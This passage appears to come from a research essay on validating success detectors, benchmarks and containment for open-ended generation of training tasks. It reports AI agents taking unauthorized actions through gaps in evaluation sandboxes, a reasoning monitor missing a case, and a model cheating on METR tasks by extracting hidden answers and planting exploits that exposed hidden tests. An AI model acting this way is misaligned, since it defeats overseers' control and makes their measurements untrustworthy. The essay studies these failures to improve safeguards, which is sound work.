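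It is unclear whether faulty training environments contributed to the biased reasoning. Anthropic suspected in August that they had, but later investigated and found no single root cause. The biased reasoning also did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which is evidence against a simple link.

These incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, and they show the harm that faulty environments can cause when the agents in them are highly capable. None of these accounts describes the environments as open-endedly generated, and the incidents provide no evidence that open-ended generation makes such failures more frequent.

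Anthropic advises its partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because an agent that can't complete its task often looks for other ways to do it, including ones outside the exercise. Generated environments may contain many impossible tasks, as the study of generated websites found. An impossible task in a sealed simulator wastes training time, but if the simulator's boundary has a gap, the task may also lead the agent to use it.

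The containment boundary could also become harder to define. *OMNI-EPIC* proposes going beyond a single physics simulator by letting its language models write any code, including code that downloads, installs or modifies other simulators. This would greatly widen the range of tasks, but the program creating the environment would need permissions that designers normally deny to anything they want to contain.

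### Safeguards and what they cost

Isolation is the most direct protection against the third kind of failure. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the evaluations had been cut off from the internet as intended. It had relied mostly on each environment's configuration for this isolation. Its new rules require a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, a check before every evaluation, and a monitor that can end a run immediately.

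Isolation narrows the range of environments available for training, because an agent without internet access can practise only on copies of websites, which may differ from the originals. Isolation also takes time. OpenAI now requires its strictest safeguards for work with its Astra models, and a significant number of training and evaluation jobs remained paused until engineers could move them.

Monitors add protection but also make mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitoring during training may also teach an agent to evade detection, so Anthropic modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging this.

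Reviewing a sample of tasks takes people's time, and rare problems need large samples. If one task in every 1,000 teaches an unwanted skill, a reviewer who reads 100 random tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such task. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires reading about 3,000 tasks, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. Sheth and colleagues suggest having cheap monitors screen every task and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. This saves time if the monitors catch the right cases and the reviewers take their warnings seriously, which Anthropic's reviewers did not always do.

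People could instead select which tasks the generator builds on, as breeders select animals. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that this can be far too expensive at scale. They suggest training a model of human preferences to make some of these selections, but that model could also be wrong.

**Limits on task domains** deliberately narrow the range of what a generator can produce. Sheth and colleagues propose keeping the search close to behaviour already known to be safe, or capping how much more complex each new artifact may be than the last. Such limits would suit a generator of driving or medical tasks better than one that designs games. But they may exclude a useful stepping stone without the designer ever knowing.

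Ecoffet and colleagues describe a way to measure this loss. A quality-diversity algorithm would try to find good solutions in a list of desirable niches without ever finding one in a list of forbidden niches. Comparing the result with an unrestricted run would show the loss caused by the restriction. In a simpler version, the algorithm would collect as many different robot policies as possible without trying any that hits a wall. This is difficult because the algorithm has to identify a dangerous policy before running it.

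**Stopping rules** specify when generation or training must halt and what must happen before it resumes. The interruptions of 2026 give some idea of the cost of halting, although they followed problems the companies had already found.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | One training run, which went back to an earlier version of the model | Three days of training lost | Changes to the environments |
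| Anthropic, April | All changes to its production training environments | About a month | A common specification, and a new review of every repaired environment |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | A new monitor, with manual review for some environments |
| OpenAI, August | Astra workloads below the new security standard | Until moved | Stricter isolation |

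Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its August pause to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training, for two weeks.

Recovering from a fault is more complicated for a generator with an archive. Anthropic could return to a model saved before the unwanted behaviour appeared, but a system like OMNI-EPIC may already have used a faulty task to generate later tasks and supply their starting policies. Removing the faulty task's effects would require a record of which tasks and policies descended from it, and deleting them all would also discard sound tasks that built on it.

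## The case for validating the measuring instruments first

A faulty success detector is easiest to repair before a generator has built anything on its verdicts. After that, every wrong verdict may have descendants in the archive. This is the practical reason for measuring an instrument's errors before the generator runs. The full argument has three premises:

1. The same instruments select the generated tasks and report the progress.
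2. Selection favours tasks on which the instruments make flattering errors.
3. Once the generator runs, tasks and agents change together, so instrument error is hard to separate from real gain.

If all three premises hold, researchers should first measure the error on cases where they know the right answer. The first premise is true of most of these systems. In OMNI-EPIC, for example, the success functions determine both which tasks enter the archive as learned and how many tasks ANNECS counts.

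### Why selection favours errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which a measured score X̂ is the true value X plus independent noise Z. Leaving out a small error term, the expected true value of something that scores x̂ is:

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the true worth of a batch of tasks averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in their scores averages 0 with the same standard deviation. A task that scores 70 then has an expected worth of 60, so half of its 20-point lead over the average is expected to be noise. Choosing high-scoring tasks still helps, but by less than the difference in scores.

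Optimising a measure may stop helping if large errors in it are common enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the measure's error. If they are more common in the goal, optimising the measure remains useful. As they become more common in the error, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When extreme values were rare in both, this didn't change the kind of outcome. Theory therefore can't settle how much harm an unvalidated instrument will do, because the harm depends on the instrument's errors, which someone has to measure.

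A generator with an archive can also pass errors on. Suppose 10 of the first 100 tasks have a checker that passes every attempt, the other checkers are perfect, and the agent really solves 20% of tasks of either kind. The archive records 28 tasks as solved, and 10 of them have the faulty checker. If each new task copies its checker from a random task in that group, the next two rounds look like this:

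| Round | Tasks with the faulty checker | Reported as solved | Really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 28 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 49 | 20 |
| 3 | 74 | 79 | 20 |

The reported figure nearly triples even though the agent learns nothing. Real generators wouldn't copy faults this faithfully, so the figure would rise more slowly, which would look even more like learning.

### What a detector's errors do to the count

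In OMNI-EPIC's user study, people agreed with the success functions 72.7% of the time. As an illustration, assume a detector that is right 72.7% of the time on solved tasks and equally often on unsolved ones. The share of tasks it reports as solved is:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here θ is the share actually solved. The sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that the detector correctly labels a success, and the specificity, q₀, is the chance that it correctly labels a failure.

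If agents solve none of 100 tasks, the detector reports about 27 successes. It reports about 36 if they solve 20 and about 45 if they solve 40, so the reported number rises by only 25% when the true number doubles. With 20 tasks solved, about 22 of the 36 reported successes are false, so about 60% of the tasks in the archive's "learned" group would be unsolved.

The error rates may not be equal. If 70% of the attempts in a user study succeeded, each detector below would agree with people 72.7% of the time.

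| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reports with 0 solved | With 20 solved | With 40 solved | Apparent rise from 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 72.7% | 72.7% | 27 | 36 | 45 | 25% |
| Lenient | 90% | 32% | 68 | 72 | 77 | 6% |
| Strict | 61% | 100% | 0 | 12 | 24 | 100% |

The strict detector undercounts successes, but it shows the doubling correctly and never adds an unsolved task to the learned group. The lenient detector hides almost all of the improvement. An overall agreement rate can't distinguish the two, so validation has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately.

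### Correcting the count, and when that fails

Researchers who know both error rates can work backwards from the reported share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the balanced detector's 36.4%, this gives (0.364 + 0.727 − 1) / 0.454, or 20%, which is the true share. The formula requires q₀ + q₁ to exceed 1, meaning the detector does better than guessing. It also assumes the error rates were estimated from enough labelled cases and still apply to the tasks under test.

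In one example from Lee and colleagues, a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labelled cases, provided the judge has scored a very large number of others. A generator's run usually gives the judge far fewer cases to score. For the balanced detector, with 100 tasks and 200 labelled attempts (half successes, half failures), their variance formula gives a margin of about 26 percentage points either side of an estimate of 20%, which is too wide to distinguish 20 solved tasks from 40.

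Even with unlimited tasks, the margin would be about 16 points, and reducing it to 5 would take roughly 2,000 labels. A detector that was right 95% of the time would give a margin of about 10 points with the original 100 tasks and 200 labels. Improving a poor detector is therefore more useful than correcting its results.

The labels also have to cover both kinds of case. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of titles that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

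Constant error rates are a reasonable assumption for some fixed collections. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to measure a language model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) at recognising when two reviewers made similar comments. It then used these rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs, acknowledging that this assumes the rates are the same for all of them. The assumption is much harder to defend for a generator, which is meant to produce tasks unlike its earlier ones.

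Lee and colleagues show that the correction can remain valid when the mix of cases changes, but only if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines cases where this condition fails. The correction divides by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one language model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

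The same problem could arise between early and late versions of an agent. Suppose the balanced detector's error rates were measured on an early agent that solves 40% of its tasks. A later agent solves 50%, but in ways the detector often misses, so the detector's sensitivity drops to 50%. The corrected share then falls from 40% to 25%, even though the agent has improved.

### Three answers for one model

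In tests of the most capable models, instrument error can also exceed the gain researchers are trying to measure. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed suite of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

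| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and behind Claude Mythos. Whether the model appears to be an advance therefore depends on how the cheating is scored.

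METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The tasks in the suite were fixed, so the difficulty came from the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that an instrument can become unreliable as agents improve, even without a generator. It also counts against validating only once, at the start, since a check on models that seldom cheated would have given little warning.

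### A replacement benchmark with the same kind of fault

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can make changes to real software, using a hidden set of tests to check each change. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark whose problems had increasingly leaked into training data. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

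In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

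Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions didn't mention. Others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. The two reviews differed most on these weak tests. The engineers identified them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones. Those passes might come from weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements or answers the model had already seen. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

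The 30% figure is uncertain. OpenAI's deeper reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed faults in the other 445. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This range may be below 30% partly because its definition is narrower, since a task with weak tests is broken but still solvable.

These errors also arose without a generator, but the case shows the problem with adopting an instrument before auditing it. For about five months, OpenAI recommended that developers track progress with a benchmark in which nearly a third of the tasks were faulty.

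### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

Even a benchmark with perfect tests may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to represent. OMNI-EPIC's check for the construction-site task, for example, could work exactly as written without measuring whether the robot can clear a site.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as a definition of "open-endedness" would be.

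The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since. The reviewers' judgments were also only moderately consistent. For 46 papers they reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Using more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because they may share a fault. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers need to analyze benchmark results with the formal models of measurement theory, which psychologists use to test and refine their instruments.

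Agent evaluations can lose validity at several stages. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes that these losses multiply, so that V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where the factors are the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the judging. If the stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains. Caban presents the formula as a heuristic. It assumes that the losses are independent, and he couldn't put a number on the judging stage for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. Its output isn't a measurement, but the formula is a useful warning that three moderately good stages can make a poor instrument.

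The individual faults Caban collects are more concrete. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Changing the language model that played the customer shifted agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Of the 55 evaluation papers he surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement, but he chose the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may not be typical.

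### A validation procedure

For a system like OMNI-EPIC, validation could proceed as follows:

1. **Label known cases.** People watch at least 100 successful and 100 failed attempts without seeing the detector's verdict. (*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have influenced the labels.) The failures should include agents that do nothing, agents that act at random and deliberate attempts to cheat.
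2. **Set the pass mark beforehand.** It should depend on the smallest gain the researchers want to detect. For agreement between raters, Caban suggests a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for decisions about deployment, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the balanced detector would score about 0.45.
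3. **Measure a random generator.** Its score is the level that chance alone can produce.
4. **Measure a generator known to stagnate**, such as a program that keeps rewording and recolouring the same ten tasks. The progress score should level off.
5. **Measure a sequence known to progress**, in which people have made each stage require a new skill. Otherwise an instrument that never reports progress would pass the two previous tests.
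6. **Repeat the runs with different random seeds.** With the rank test that *OMNI-EPIC* uses, three runs in each group are too few. Four can give an exact two-sided p-value as low as 0.03, and five can reach 0.008.
7. **Use an independent judge** that neither proposes nor filters tasks, and have people check a sample of its verdicts.
8. **Reserve held-out tasks** and audit them as carefully as the detector.
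9. **Recheck as the tasks change.** People label a new sample at fixed intervals, and an early agent attempts the new tasks. If the early agent's reported success rate rises although it has had no more training, the tasks have become easier or the detector more lenient.

The shadow copies used in artificial life are a precedent for the random generator. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes one for a simulated ecosystem. Other studies of that ecosystem had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals to identify adaptive activity. Comparing the ecosystem with its shadow copy put the threshold at 50, because the two looked nearly the same between 10 and 50. Without the shadow copy, researchers would have counted a good deal of chance as adaptation.

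A stagnating generator that endlessly rewords ten tasks would be a particularly useful test of ANNECS-OMNI, which counts newly solved tasks only if a language model judges them interesting. The test would help show whether that judge is too lenient. In *OMNI-EPIC*'s main runs, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI gave identical results, which the researchers interpret as a sign that all the learned tasks were interesting. But a judge that approved everything would have produced the same result, and an earlier filter had already removed tasks that a language model considered boring.

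The seventh step doesn't necessarily require a judge from a different company. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a judge from the same company as one of the four models it assessed, and compared the judge's bias on that model's output with its bias on the others'. The figures were almost identical (−0.041 and −0.039), which suggests that the judge didn't favour its own company's model. However, this comparison wouldn't reveal a blind spot that all the models share.

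### Old cases may not represent new tasks

A detector that works on bridges and stairs may fail on the first task that involves a lever, and a generator that works well will keep producing tasks outside the range on which the detector was validated. Packard and colleagues identify a similar problem in artificial life, where researchers can gather statistics only about kinds of things they specified in advance.

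This objection limits what we can conclude when a detector passes validation, but a failure is still informative. A detector that misjudges a quarter of simple bridge crossings is unlikely to do better on complicated tasks. Rechecks can also catch large changes. If false passes rise from 5% to 20% of failed attempts, a fresh sample of 100 failed attempts would usually reveal the increase. Rechecks could still miss a rare exploit.

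Measures of open-endedness are harder to validate than success detectors. People can usually agree on whether a robot crossed a bridge, but Soros and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a gold-standard measure of open-endedness. Researchers can therefore compare a new measure only with extreme cases, such as random or stagnating generators. Borg and colleagues ask how anyone could usefully understand open-endedness without being able to judge whether a system has it, yet they also think the best existing test may need refinement for cultural evolution. The case for validating first is thus much stronger for success detectors than for scores of novelty or interest.

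### Held-out tests may be enough

If a generated curriculum produces an agent that does better on sound held-out tasks, it may not matter how many mistakes the detector made. A noisy detector can still give useful training, and the held-out test would show whether it did. This is a good objection, so researchers who can validate only one instrument should usually choose the held-out test.

But a held-out test is also a measuring instrument, and SWE-bench Pro shows how faulty one can be. A poor final result wouldn't reveal whether the generator, the detector or the learning algorithm was responsible. Researchers couldn't use the test repeatedly to steer the run, because its tasks would then no longer be held out. An ordinary test of skill may also miss unwanted behaviour learned from a faulty checker.

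### Delay and the cost of measuring

Validation takes time that researchers could spend generating tasks, so some useful stepping stones might appear later or not at all. The cost of validating success detectors is modest. *OMNI-EPIC* paid participants $0.25 per judgment. At that rate, having one person judge each of 2,000 attempts would cost about $500, and having five people judge each would cost about $2,500. Training agents to produce varied attempts would cost more, but researchers can record many attempts by the same agent.

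Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training environments showed that late validation causes delays too. But waiting for full validation of open-endedness measures could mean waiting indefinitely. A more sensible policy would let small, isolated runs go ahead and require validation before anyone expands them or reports their scores as progress.

### Measures can stifle search

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have long argued that pursuing a measured objective can prevent the discoveries it is meant to encourage, as in their maze experiments with novelty search. A validated instrument might do similar damage if its good record led researchers to discard everything it couldn't score.

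Generators like OMNI-EPIC already use detectors and judges to select tasks, so skipping validation would leave the errors in those measurements unknown. Researchers can also validate a score without optimising it. The main risk is that they will favour tasks that are easy to check, such as reaching a platform, over tasks that are hard to check, such as arranging boxes to resemble an elephant. A separate archive for tasks that no detector can judge reliably would preserve some of these as possible stepping stones.

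### Instruments and generators may have to develop together

Some faults appear only when a generator produces the tasks that expose them. Researchers also learn what to measure by watching systems run. For instance, the same paper introduced the Enhanced POET system and the ANNECS measure. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* cites Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham's view that researchers should examine the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of simply trying to quantify it.

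Better models can also help improve the measuring instruments. OpenAI says evaluation flaws are easier to find than they were a short time ago, because models can now inspect tasks and tests in much greater depth. A team that tried to perfect its detector before running a generator might spend months on problems that the next model could find in days.

These are good reasons not to insist that all the measuring come first, but they don't justify changing everything at once. Researchers could run a generator briefly, stop training, label a sample of the new tasks and repair the detector before continuing. This would let them develop the detector and the generator together while keeping the agent the same during each check.

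The experiments with verified websites and combined checkers indirectly support validating the instruments first, because they show that better instruments can lead to better agents. However, they don't compare validating first with repairing the instruments along the way.

Researchers could compare the approaches directly by giving several teams the same generator, learning algorithm and total budget, including labelling. Some teams would validate their detectors before starting, some would alternate short runs with checks, and others would repair faults only as they noticed them. An independent group would then test all the agents on audited held-out tasks and count how many of the tasks recorded as solved really were. Teams that validated first might have more accurate archives but less capable agents. If so, the best order would depend on whether the aim was to measure progress accurately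 or to train more capable agents.
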